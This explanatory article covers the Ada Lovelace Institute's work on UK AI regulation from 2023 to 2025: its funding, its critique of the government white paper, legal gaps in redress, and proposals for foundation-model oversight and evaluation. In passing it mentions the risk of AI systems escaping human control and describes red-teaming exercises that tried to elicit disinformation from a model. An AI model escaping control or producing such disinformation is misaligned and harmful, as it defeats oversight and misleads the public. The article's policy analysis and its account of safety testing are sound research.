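# The Ada Lovelace Institute and UK AI governance, 2023 to 2025

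## The institute, its directors and the 2023 white paper

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a research institute in London that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. It is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician whom many regard as one of the first computer scientists. The institute does not build AI systems and has no legal powers. Its staff, about 26 people in 2025, publish reports, brief MPs and officials, give evidence to parliamentary committees and commission surveys of the public. Between 2023 and 2025, a good deal of this work concerned how the UK should regulate AI, and much of it responded to the government's white paper of March 2023.

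### Founding, money and independence

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, announced the new institute in early 2018 and committed £5 million to it over five years. Newspapers were then widely reporting Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data. Colette Bowe, one of the Foundation's trustees, argued that the public usually got to examine such technologies only after something had gone wrong. The institute was to be "an independent voice, speaking on behalf of the public interest and society".

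The eight founding partners were the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Royal Statistical Society, the Wellcome Trust, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the technology trade association techUK, and an Omidyar Network philanthropic initiative that later became Luminate. Alan Wilson, who ran the Turing Institute at the time of the announcement, became the Ada Lovelace Institute's first executive chair.

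On its *Our funders* page, the Ada Lovelace Institute claims independence from "Government, academic institutions and the private sector". It rightly does not claim independence from the Nuffield Foundation. The Foundation describes the institute as semi-autonomous, with its own governing structure and terms of reference, but legally part of the Foundation, whose trustees keep overall responsibility. The Foundation also appoints the institute's director.

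Independence from government and industry is easier to check, because the Nuffield Foundation's accounts separate its own money from restricted funds, which outside donors give for a stated purpose. The Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2023* (2024) gives the figures for 2022 and 2023, and its *Annual report 2025* (2026) gives those for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Institute's spending | From restricted outside funds | Outside share |
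|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.72m | £1.13m | 42% |
| 2023 | £2.99m | £0.57m | 19% |
| 2024 | £3.23m | £1.62m | 50% |
| 2025 | £2.87m | £0.70m | 24% |

The Foundation has set aside money for the institute up to 2029, so losing any one outside donor would not close it. But in some years outside money paid for close to half the institute's work. The institute lists the Health Foundation, Luminate and the Arts and Humanities Research Council among these donors, and the MacArthur Foundation's grant page *Nuffield Foundation* lists $500,000 over two years from 2023. None of the four is an AI company. The industry is linked to the institute through techUK, which helped found it, and through Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology firms started and that the institute joined in 2023.

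The institute had closer links to the state, at least on individual projects. The publicly funded Arts and Humanities Research Council funds Bridging Responsible AI Divides, a national research programme that the institute launched with the University of Edinburgh and the BBC. In 2023 the institute also wrote two reports through the Government's Science and Analysis R&D Programme. One covered ways to assess the risks of AI systems, and the other, *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), covered how government could monitor the development and use of AI. The institute's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) is an agreement with the AI Regulation Policy Team at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the department that had published the white paper.

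The institute was working with the department in the same year that it criticised the department's plan. The timing gives some reassurance that this access did not soften its criticism, since *Keeping an eye on AI* and the institute's long critique of the white paper are both dated July 2023.

### Carly Kind and *Regulate to innovate*

The institute's first director, Carly Kind, started on 15 July 2019. She was a human rights lawyer and a former legal director of Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance by states and companies. In the Nuffield Foundation's announcement, *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, she called the ethical and equitable governance of AI "the most pressing challenge to individual rights and societal values we face".

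Under Kind, the institute made its main early case for regulating AI in the UK. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government set out to make the country an "AI superpower" and promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022. In November 2021, Farmer and Parker (2021) advised officials on what the white paper should contain in *Regulate to innovate*. They drew on the institute's earlier research and on two workshops held in April and May 2021 with academics, civil servants, regulators and campaigners.

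Farmer and Parker argued that AI systems raise some of the same legal problems wherever people use them: who acted, what caused the harm, who is responsible for it, and who was in control. But the details differ greatly between sectors such as banking and healthcare. Because neither sector-specific rules nor a single general code could cover both the shared problems and the details, they proposed using both. A central government body would oversee statutory rules for AI in every domain, and each regulator would write a code of practice for its own sector. They also asked for more money for regulators, formal ways for regulators to share staff skills and intelligence, and a review of whether regulators needed new powers.

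Two terms from their report recur throughout the debate. *Ex ante* rules apply before a system is used and aim to prevent harm, for example by requiring that a recruitment tool be tested for bias before it is sold. *Ex post* measures aim to remedy harm that has already happened, as when a rejected applicant brings a discrimination claim. A regime that relies on *ex post* measures needs people who know that an AI system has wronged them and can afford to seek a remedy.

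As the title suggests, Farmer and Parker wanted to persuade a government that cared most about growth. They wrote that good regulation "will be the brakes that allow us to drive" safely into new territory. Clear rules, they argued, let companies experiment without fear of legal trouble, give the public confidence and keep foreign markets open to British firms. They supported this mostly by analogy, citing Britain's life sciences and financial technology industries as sectors that grew under firm regulation. These examples make the claim plausible but do not measure how AI rules would affect investment. Farmer and Parker also did not examine the government's premise that wider use of AI would raise growth.

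### The white paper

The government published its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, about a year later than planned. White papers set out what a government intends to do, often ahead of a bill, but this one was not linked to a bill.

At the time the UK had "no holistic body of law" for AI, in the words of the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). Companies had to work out how general statutes on human rights, equality and data protection applied to their systems, along with the special regimes for products such as medical devices. The government left these laws in place and laid five principles over them, loosely modelled on a set from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries:

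- **Safety, security and robustness.** AI systems should work reliably and securely, and those responsible should keep looking for risks and managing them.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its results.
- **Fairness.** Systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
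- **Accountability and governance.** Someone identifiable should answer for a system at each stage of its life.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should have a way to dispute a harmful decision or outcome.

Existing regulators were to apply these principles in their own fields, using the powers they already had. For example, the medicines regulator would decide what safety meant for diagnostic software, and the Financial Conduct Authority would decide what fairness meant for credit scoring. There would be no new AI regulator, and existing regulators would at first have no legal obligation to act. The government expected to add a duty to have regard to the principles later, when parliamentary time allowed, but kept open the option of never doing so if regulators managed well without it. Even that duty would be fairly weak, because regulators would have to take the principles into account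 but would gain no new power to enforce them.

To keep the framework coherent, the government promised central functions. Officials would monitor how well it worked, assess risks that cut across sectors, look for new ones, help regulators interpret the principles consistently, and keep the UK's approach compatible with other countries'. They would also support innovators with advice and places to test products under a regulator's supervision.

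The government's main reason for this design was that the risk of AI depends on its use. A chatbot that sorts customer enquiries for a clothes shop may share most of its technology with one that helps to diagnose patients, but the two need different rules. The government concluded that the state should regulate uses rather than the technology, and that the bodies which already understood those uses should do it. Ministers also feared that rigid new legislation would burden businesses, hold back innovation and go out of date as the technology changed. They thought a single AI regulator would add confusion and get in the way of the existing ones. But they accepted that leaving each regulator entirely to itself would produce a patchwork of rules that small firms in particular would struggle with, so they included the shared principles and central functions.

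For the same reason, the government avoided a fixed legal definition of AI. It instead described AI systems as adaptive, because they learn from data and can behave in ways their makers did not plan, and autonomous, because they can act without a person deciding each step.

The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence*, an explainer from the London think tank, points out that this approach depends on every regulator maintaining its own expertise and keeping up with the models. The central functions could help regulators with knowledge, but could not by themselves give them powers that Parliament had not granted.

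Foundation models are difficult to govern with a policy of regulating uses. They are AI models trained on broad data that can do many different tasks and on which other companies build their own products; the models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. The developer is upstream, and the organisations and people who use the resulting products are downstream. If a fault in the model shows up in both a bank's product and a school's, a regulator of banks or of schools deals only with the downstream effects. The government knew the institute's work on this problem and cited its blog post on the value chain of general-purpose AI three times in the white paper.

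The institute claims more influence than those citations show. In *Regulating AI in the UK* it wrote that the government had "adopted several recommendations" from *Regulate to innovate*, such as domain-neutral statutory rules for regulators to implement and new central functions to oversee and support that work.

The second example holds up reasonably well. Farmer and Parker had asked for a central function in government, and the white paper promised several, although theirs was meant to oversee binding rules and the government's were mainly meant to support and monitor. The first example is harder to accept. The government adopted principles that apply in every domain but declined to make them statutory, and the institute's first reaction to the white paper was to criticise the lack of legislation. The government took up the general design of the 2021 proposal without its legal force. It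 may not have taken even that from the institute, since officials could have reached a similar design by other routes.

### Francine Bennett and Gaia Marcus

Kind was still director when the white paper came out. According to the Nuffield Foundation's summary of the institute's first response, the institute welcomed the government's engagement with the harms of AI but criticised the government for proposing no legislation. The BBC, *The Times* and *The Guardian* covered the response.

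The fuller response came under an interim director, Francine Bennett. The Ada Lovelace Institute announced in *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023) that she would cover Kind's maternity leave from May to December. Bennett, a data scientist, had co-founded a consultancy, worked at a biotech company that uses AI to find treatments for rare diseases, and sat on the institute's board since 2019. Kind left in February 2024 to become Australia's Privacy Commissioner, according to the Nuffield Foundation's notice *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. Bennett stayed on longer than planned, until her successor arrived.

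Most of the institute's best-known work on UK policy dates from those months. It published its first national survey of attitudes to AI in June 2023. *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July with 18 recommendations, argued that international agreements on AI safety would probably achieve little without strong domestic rules, and that Britain's claim to leadership depended on "getting the domestic regime right". Bennett made a related argument at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. She was one of a handful of people there from civil society, and used the closing session to ask governments to put people and society at the centre of their discussions. The institute thought the summit's initial idea of safety was too narrow.

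On 2 April 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) announced that Gaia Marcus would become its director in June. Marcus had worked mostly in government, where she led the National Data Strategy and held senior posts at the Office for National Statistics and the levelling-up department, but she had also worked for charities. The institute did not soften its public position on legislation after appointing her. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the institute spent that year calling for statutory powers to replace voluntary arrangements with AI companies. It made the case at the Seoul summit in May, before Marcus arrived, and again at a meeting in San Francisco. It also wanted "AI safety" to cover deepfakes, disinformation and discrimination in hiring as well as bioweapons and loss of control.

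The institute's main publications in Marcus's first year were *Under the radar?*, a study of how well tests of foundation models work, and a second national survey, published in March 2025. Mark Say (2024) reported on the study in July 2024 in *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*. A new three-year strategy followed in 2025, written amid what the Nuffield Foundation calls "deregulatory headwinds worldwide". It gave more attention to AI in public services and to the distribution of power. Marcus's own remarks on UK policy have shifted in the same direction. On the social network Bluesky, Marcus (2025) listed points she had made to a parliamentary science committee, including that people use the success of narrow AI tools to justify investment in generative AI, which is a different thing, and that AI pilots do not fix the public sector's old IT systems and poor data.

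## The July 2023 critique of the government's plan

The institute published *Regulating AI in the UK* on 18 July 2023, almost four months after the white paper. Its main author, Matt Davies, asked whether regulators could put the AI principles into practice, but did not dispute the principles themselves.

The Ada Lovelace Institute judged the plan on coverage, capability and urgency. It asked whether the principles would reach the whole economy, whether regulators and the groups that help people hold companies to account had the powers and money they needed, and whether the government would act before risky uses of AI became hard to reverse.

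Davies drew on a legal analysis, a national survey, three papers that the government's Office for AI had commissioned, and two roundtables. Attendees included DeepMind, the Trades Union Congress and two regulators for which the institute then requested more money. The institute said that attending did not mean endorsing the report.

### Coverage

A plan that relies on existing regulators works best in sectors that already have a strong one. The regulators of banks and drug companies set conditions in advance and can punish companies, and they could add the AI principles to their usual checks. No regulator has that role for recruitment, much of retail, or the way government departments run benefits and look for tax fraud. Schools and police forces answer to several bodies with uneven powers.

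In these areas, people depend mainly on two general laws: the UK GDPR, which governs personal data, and the Equality Act 2010, which forbids discrimination. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK GDPR and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces the Equality Act, and each regulator has to cover the whole economy.

The government was trying to loosen one of those laws. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the UK GDPR barred organisations from leaving decisions with legal or similarly serious effects entirely to a machine. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before Parliament, would have lifted that bar for many decisions and required safeguards instead, such as a way to contest the result. It would also have applied most duties to document and assess the use of personal data only to "high-risk processing", and limited the ICO's freedom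 to issue guidance independently of ministers.

The institute's first recommendation was to rethink these changes. It argued that the government could not safely weaken existing law while relying on it to govern AI. It also asked for a review of whether the GDPR and the Equality Act protect people affected by AI, and for new rights where they do not.

Going to court was expensive, and courts and tribunals had long backlogs. The institute therefore proposed piloting an AI ombudsman, a single place for people to take complaints in sectors with no formal scheme. The ombudsman would settle some complaints, send others to the right regulator, and inform the government about the harms people were reporting. Businesses were already due to get an advisory service on the rules, but the public had been promised nothing similar.

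The institute also made two smaller recommendations. It asked the government to state plainly what rights people have when they deal with AI, and to explain who would apply the principles where no regulator had the job. To fill that gap, it suggested a "backstop regulator" linked to the ombudsman.

### AWO's three cases

The claim that existing law leaves people exposed rests largely on work by AWO, a data rights law firm. The institute gave AWO three scenarios in which AI might cause unintended harm. An employer uses it to manage shifts, a mortgage lender uses it to analyse applicants' biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the face or voice), and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a chatbot to advise people applying for benefits. AWO answered the same five questions about each.

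| Question | Shift management | Mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there legal requirements to consider in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Would a regulator be likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low/medium | Poor | Poor |
| Is there a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Is it practical to enforce that right? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

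The mortgage applicant comes out best, mainly because of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Its rules apply on top of the GDPR and the Equality Act, and AWO thought that together they might forbid the lender from using the tool as described. The FCA also deals with one sector and has strong enforcement powers, and it can receive "super-complaints", which consumer bodies bring on behalf of many customers. If the lender uses the tool anyway and treats someone unfairly, that person can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge and without a lawyer. (The published table has "with need for legal representation", evidently a slip for "without".)

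AWO considered a case in which the DWP's chatbot wrongly tells someone they cannot claim a benefit. The GDPR would probably not have stopped the department from using the chatbot. Guidance on AI in public bodies is not binding, and nobody monitors whether departments follow it. The only regulator involved is the ICO, which takes a light-touch approach to public bodies, so AWO thought it very unlikely that a regulator would prevent the error.

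Afterwards, though, the claimant can appeal against a benefit decision, or complain under the department's own maladministration scheme and then to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. The scheme is voluntary and might not cover all the losses from the bad advice, but AWO still rated this route practical.

The worker whose shifts the software cut has no such route, and would have to bring a civil claim for a breach of data protection law or go to an employment tribunal. The tribunal helps only people who have the right employment status or a protected characteristic such as race or disability, and it offers no remedy for working conditions that have simply got worse.

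In these cases, a sector regulator makes prevention more likely, and a free ombudsman makes it practical to complain afterwards. This supports the proposal for an AI ombudsman in areas such as employment. But neither helps people much if they never discover the harm. AWO rated the mortgage applicant's chances of discovering and proving the harm as poor, despite the FCA's oversight, because the applicant cannot see how the algorithm works.

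As a remedy, the institute suggested a right to meaningful information about the logic behind a particular decision, including decisions a person makes with a machine's help. It made this suggestion in a box on transparency rather than among its 18 headline recommendations, although an ombudsman would depend on such a right.

AWO's analysis shows where the law can fail, but not how often. The institute picked three cases in which harm was possible, and AWO alone judged them. The rating terms vary between questions and have no published definitions, so another lawyer could reasonably have rated some answers differently. AWO also assumed that the government would carry out its plans and that the data bill would pass as drafted.

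Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at AWO, described the problem more cautiously than the institute did. He told Computer Weekly, in *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, that gaps mean harms "may not be sufficiently prevented or addressed". The institute wrote in its summary table that safeguards "don't properly protect people".

The institute and AWO repeated the exercise in late 2025 with four cases involving AI assistants. They again struggled to find any effective legal route to redress, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms*. That article came from the institute, and AWO again did the legal work, so it extends the finding to newer products but does not independently confirm it.

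### Capability

Even where a regulator exists, it may be unable to apply the principles. Regulators must put their statutory duties first, and some had warned the government that they might have no legal basis for considering principles Parliament had not enacted. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore recommended giving regulators a statutory duty to have regard to the principles.

It also recognised that a regulator could easily satisfy such a duty by mentioning the principles in a strategy document without changing what it did. So it wanted regulators to report to Parliament against set targets and to publish data that would let outsiders judge whether they were reducing the risks. AWO's analysis partly supports this extra pressure. It found that the ICO and EHRC lacked powers, resources and information, but also that they "have not always made full use of the powers they have".

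Regulators' powers vary widely. Auditing an AI system requires access to its code and data, which not all regulators can demand. The institute asked the government to consider a common set of powers for every regulator, including the power to get information from AI developers and to hold them to *ex ante* safety requirements. Without such powers, regulators would have to deal with the downstream users of a faulty foundation model and might never reach its developer.

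Liability raises the same difficulty. The institute argued that the market may push the risk onto smaller firms and members of the public downstream, even though companies could in theory use contracts to place responsibility on whoever can best prevent the harm. It added that British AI firms tend to work downstream and so would carry much of that risk, which would matter to a government interested in growth. It wanted legislation to clarify who is liable and possibly to move some of the liability upstream, but did not say how to divide it.

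The institute also wanted far more money for regulators. It compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, medicines, road and rail, where regulation costs tens of millions of pounds or more a year, and argued that AI would need funding on a similar scale. It based this argument on the comparison rather than a costing, and did not estimate how many extra staff the ICO or EHRC would need or what those staff would do.

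The remaining recommendations under this test concerned bodies outside government. The institute wanted consumer groups, unions and charities to have funded roles in regulation and in helping people complain. It pointed to Open Banking, a scheme for sharing bank data, which had appointed civil society members to its expert groups but drew criticism for not funding their participation. It also supported technical standards and independent audits of AI systems, but warned policymakers not to expect too much from the young AI audit industry.

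### Urgency and the case for waiting

The government expected to have the first version of its framework in place by about mid-2024. The institute thought this reasonable for an ordinary policy of such breadth, but too slow when companies were already building foundation models into search engines and office software. It argued that bad practices would be harder to fix by then. Its last six recommendations, mostly about foundation models, followed from this third test.

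Ministers thought that acting too early was the greater risk. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) accepted that every country would eventually need some binding rules on AI. But it argued that acting before the government properly understood the risks would mean losing some of the technology's benefits and make it harder to adapt to new dangers. It said the government would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

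DSIT kept to the white paper's plan to postpone the duty to have regard. It asked 14 bodies, including the Bank of England and the schools inspectorate Ofsted, to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024, and promised to look for gaps in regulators' powers.

Responses to the consultation had largely supported the institute's diagnosis. Most respondents backed the statutory duty, thought existing routes to redress were inadequate, and doubted that existing law would allocate responsibility fairly. Some asked for an AI ombudsman. People who answer consultations are not a cross-section of the public, and nearly all of these respondents also agreed with the government that existing regulators should take the lead. But DSIT conceded one of the institute's main points, that the effect of existing law on developers of the most capable models was unlikely to reduce the risks sufficiently.

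The case for waiting is much stronger for some recommendations than for others. In early 2024 nobody could be sure what AI models would do two years later, and detailed rules written for the models of the day might soon have become outdated. But a worker who cannot afford to bring a claim has that problem whatever the next model can do. The government could have run an ombudsman pilot cheaply and ended it if it failed. DSIT replied that regulators were already applying the principle of contestability and redress within their remits, but that does not help people in sectors that have no regulator.

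### What became of the recommendations

The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill never became law. It was still in the House of Lords when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called an election for July 2024, and it fell when the parliamentary session ended. The new Labour government introduced its own bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025.

The institute had singled out the earlier bill's cuts to the accountability framework for criticism. The Act left those cuts out, but there is no clear evidence that the institute's criticism was the reason.

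The Act's rules on automated decisions closely follow the earlier bill. Organisations may now fully automate most serious decisions if they tell the person affected, let them comment on and contest the result, and have a human intervene if asked. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. These limits might cover the mortgage check, depending on whether the lender used biometrics to identify applicants. AWO had assumed the earlier bill would pass. It failed, but the law on automated decisions ended up much as AWO expected.

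The government gave regulators some money, but far less than the institute had in mind. In February 2024 DSIT announced a £10 million package to build up their AI expertise. An equal split among the 14 bodies it asked for plans would have given each about £700,000. Two years later, a parliamentary committee was still hearing that regulators needed more funding and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

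Parliament has not created the duty to have regard. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that no AI bill had appeared by October 2026. The promised review of regulators' powers is closer to what the institute had asked for. But the House of Commons science committee, which welcomed the review in *Governance of AI* (2024), had also recommended it, so it is hard to tell who persuaded the government.

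The government has not set up or piloted an AI ombudsman. It did fund the advisory service, in which four regulators help businesses with new AI and digital products. So the imbalance the institute noticed in 2023 remained.

Liability is also unresolved. The Law Commission (2025), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, said only that civil or criminal liability for AI might be a future project. Lawyers are still debating which doctrines fit. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, argues that vicarious liability, under which an employer can answer for an employee's wrongs, suits AI badly because the law does not treat an AI system as another person. It prefers duties that an organisation cannot delegate.

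The institute's request that most closely matched a later outcome was a modest one, for wider use of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish details of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions. DSIT announced in February 2024 that it would make the standard compulsory for all government departments. But officials had developed and piloted the standard themselves, so they may well have taken this step anyway.

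### The Joint Committee's report of 2026

Three years after the institute's critique, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, reached a similar conclusion. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten oral evidence sessions.

The committee found the law patchy and confusing, with gaps that leave people harmed by AI unable to get redress. It thought developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm. It also wanted stronger rules on automated decisions, even though Parliament had rewritten them only the year before. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), added that having a "human in the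 loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement.

This agreement carries some weight because the committee took evidence from regulators, technology companies, academics and the AI minister. But its inquiry was not wholly independent of the institute's work. Michael Birtwistle, who contributed to the 2023 report, appeared before the committee on 29 October 2025, at a session covered in Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*. The committee therefore heard the institute's views, though his appearance does not show that they changed its conclusions.

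The committee went much further than the institute on remedies. In 2023 the institute was willing to work through existing regulators, and often asked ministers only to "explore" or "consider" a change. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill and a single independent regulator with power to impose sanctions. That regulator would also be the central point of contact for concerns about AI, which resembles part of the institute's idea for an ombudsman.

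High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and the law would ban some uses. According to Rijo, the proposed bans cover inferring people's emotions and developing very powerful systems that could escape human control. The institute's 2023 report did not propose a list of banned uses.

The government had two months to respond, until mid-November 2026. A new prime minister had taken office shortly before the committee reported and had given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a wider role and a seat at Cabinet meetings. The response was still due when Rijo wrote on 3 October, and it is unclear whether the government has responded since.

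## Rules and tests for foundation models

Most regulators look at a product when a company sells it or a customer uses it, so they see a foundation model only once it is part of a product. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in July 2023 that this makes it hard even to assign blame. If a bank's chatbot gives harmful advice, the financial regulator may be unable to tell whether the bank caused the fault or the fault was already in the model it bought.

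The institute also thought that rules organised by use would always have gaps, because foundation models can gain new abilities as developers train them with more data and computing power. It thought a small regulator might struggle to challenge the few very large companies that build the leading models and employ much of the expertise. The share of AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. The institute was also concerned that some developers let anyone download their models, which makes the models harder to control afterwards.

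Public bodies that use foundation models face the same problem, since they often get them inside office software, browsers or a supplier's product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (October 2023) drew on a review of available documents, two roundtables and a legal consultancy's search of UK law and guidance for anything that covered these models. The Institute found that existing guidance gave public bodies a baseline but might need strengthening. Its most practical advice was to compare a foundation model with older, better-tested tools before adopting it. It also recommended small pilots, independent audits and public involvement, though a council could take all these steps and still not know what data its supplier's model was trained on.

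### Reporting and monitoring

The last six recommendations in *Regulating AI in the UK* dealt mainly with foundation models. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to make time for a law that would give regulators powers over developers before a model's release and compel developers to disclose information. Meanwhile, it wanted the government to review how well regulators could enforce data protection, equality and copyright law against these models, because it doubted that many popular ones complied. It also asked for pilot projects to monitor AI, a broad agenda for the coming AI summit, and public investment in useful technology that the market neglects, such as data tools for councils. It did not want the state to build a rival to GPT-4, which it thought unlikely to be worth the cost.

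Under the reporting rules, developers would tell the government when they started a large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. They would also share the results of their own audits and give access to training data. The institute suggested starting with voluntary agreements or contracts, since Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised the government early or priority access to models. The duties would become compulsory later. The institute wanted the rules to cover every powerful foundation model available in the UK, because it thought "frontier" models were too hard to define.

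In *Keeping an eye on AI*, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that the government needed its own information about AI. Officials turn thousands of prices into an inflation figure, but they had no comparable measure for AI and relied on what companies chose to publish. OpenAI, for example, had released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. The institute suggested a central body to deal directly with developers. If regulators in several sectors noticed similar faults, this body could trace them to a shared model and question its developer once, instead of each regulator doing so separately.

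The institute proposed starting at once with a public record of AI harms, regular monitoring of computing use, and requests for notice of training runs. It admitted that nobody yet knew how much warning the government would need or how it could use that warning. It also warned that computing power might become a poorer guide to a model's abilities as training grew more efficient.

Later evidence supports that warning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models of that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A US executive order of October 2023 had set its reporting threshold at that number. A British rule with the same threshold would have missed those models, so a useful reporting duty would also have to depend on what models can do.

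### The dispute over "AI safety"

In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce to lead research on AI safety. It put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge, and in June said Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the taskforce and the summit but pointed out that "AI safety" had no settled meaning.

It wanted the term to cover four kinds of harm. AI systems can cause harm by accident, as when a self-driving car crashes or a recruitment tool discriminates. People can misuse them, for example to produce misinformation. They can also do structural harm by changing the job market or weakening democratic institutions. Finally, companies can cause harm while building the systems, through poor working conditions, environmental damage or improper use of personal data. In a briefing shortly before the summit, the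 Ada Lovelace Institute (2023) stressed how much computing power, energy and data it takes to train a foundation model.

Others were more worried about extreme risks, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons or escapes human control. The institute thought the two camps had less to disagree about than they believed, because both sets of risks called for the same institutional capabilities, above all regulators who could scrutinise the developers of foundation models.

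In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues considered only models that might seriously threaten public safety. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting by developers, outside scrutiny before release, and enforcement that might include licences. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted most of these measures.

An institution that can examine a model still has to decide what to look for, because a small team cannot test for everything. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires biologists and security clearances. Testing whether it discriminates against job applicants requires knowledge of recruitment and of the employer's own system. An ombudsman can get compensation for a rejected applicant, but nobody can put right a catastrophe afterwards, so people who fear one also want measures that do little about discrimination, such as protecting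 models from theft or halting a dangerous training run.

There is a reasonable case for a specialist body that concentrates on extreme risks. Discrimination was already covered by a law and a regulator, though an overstretched one, while no British regulator was responsible for the risk of a pandemic designed with AI. DSIT made a similar argument when it set the summit's scope as misuse and loss of control of the most advanced models. It said that existing international processes and each country's domestic policy could better deal with bias and misinformation. But Britain's domestic policy was the white paper, which had the gaps that the institute had just described.

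In November 2023, governments signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that mentioned bias and privacy but concentrated on frontier models, so it reflected some of the institute's wording but little of its agenda. Governments and companies also agreed a plan for testing models before and after release. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes this as a commitment "in principle" by the major developers, and only for certain models. The UK government turned the taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent AI Safety Institute (AISI) that would do the testing.

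### Approval before release

A month later, the institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined what AI regulators could learn from the much stricter system of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices. It drew on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review.

The FDA is strictest with Class III devices, which could cause severe harm. A company agrees a testing plan with the agency, carries out the tests and submits the results. It has to show at each "approval gate" that the product is safe and effective enough to go further. After the product goes on sale, the company must report failures, and the agency can inspect its data and processes. All this is expensive. The FDA's budget in 2023 was about $8 billion, and the companies it regulates paid around half of that in fees.

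The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that foundation models were at least as complex as Class III medical devices and might be just as dangerous. It distinguished where a risk begins from where it spreads. A racist output might begin with the training data, the developer's adjustments or the user's question, but it spreads when the developer releases the model to thousands of other businesses. The institute therefore wanted to require approval before a model's release, with evidence from independent auditors, and further approval for high-risk uses. Developers would also have to report incidents and near misses, and restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful.

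The paper acknowledged several weaknesses in the comparison. The cost of approval could shut out small companies, and regulators might come to depend on the industry's own experts. The FDA also mostly judges a product for a narrow purpose, such as treating a particular disease, but a foundation model has no such purpose.

This last weakness is the most serious. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, found that the FDA's methods fit finished applications best, because a regulator can check whether an application safely does what its maker says. For foundation models, it saw "potentially intractable challenges". Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined approval regulation more generally, in which the state grants a licence based partly or wholly on the results of required experiments. They thought a simple version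 would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because regulators would have trouble defining the product.

The institute answered the first objection by arguing that a fault in a foundation model may already be in every application built on it by the time a regulator checks them. This is a good reason to require a check on the model before applications are built on it, but it does not establish what test to use. The institute took up that problem in its next big study of foundation models.

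### *Under the radar?*

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) examined how well evaluations of foundation models work. The Institute's researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts. The summary dates this work to between January and April 2024, while the methodology section gives December 2023 to February 2024. Four interviewees worked for AI developers, four for independent evaluators and one for a government body. The others were six academics and a consultant.

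They disagreed about what counts as an evaluation. Some meant only tests of the model and its outputs, while others included studies of what happens when people use it. Most published evaluations are of the narrower kind, and the two most common methods are benchmarks and red teaming.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare models by their scores. In one benchmark for gender bias, the evaluator tells the model that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, asks which of them was the secretary, and compares how likely the model is to answer "man" or "woman". Such tests are quick and repeatable, but they cover only the biases that somebody has written questions about, and a small change in wording can change the answer. Fixed questions are also a poor guide to how a model behaves in a long conversation, and success in a bar exam does not show that a model can handle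 other legal problems. If the questions were in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers.

Red teaming is more flexible, because people or programs attack the model and adapt to its replies. In an exercise at the Royal Society, 40 postgraduates in health and climate science played roles such as a profiteer or an attention-seeker and tried to make a model produce disinformation. But qualified testers are scarce and expensive, the material can distress them, and different teams' results are hard to compare. Testers also find only the problems they think to look for. One interviewee thought red teaming was better suited to weapons risks, where experts know roughly what a dangerous answer looks like, than to discrimination, which takes many forms.

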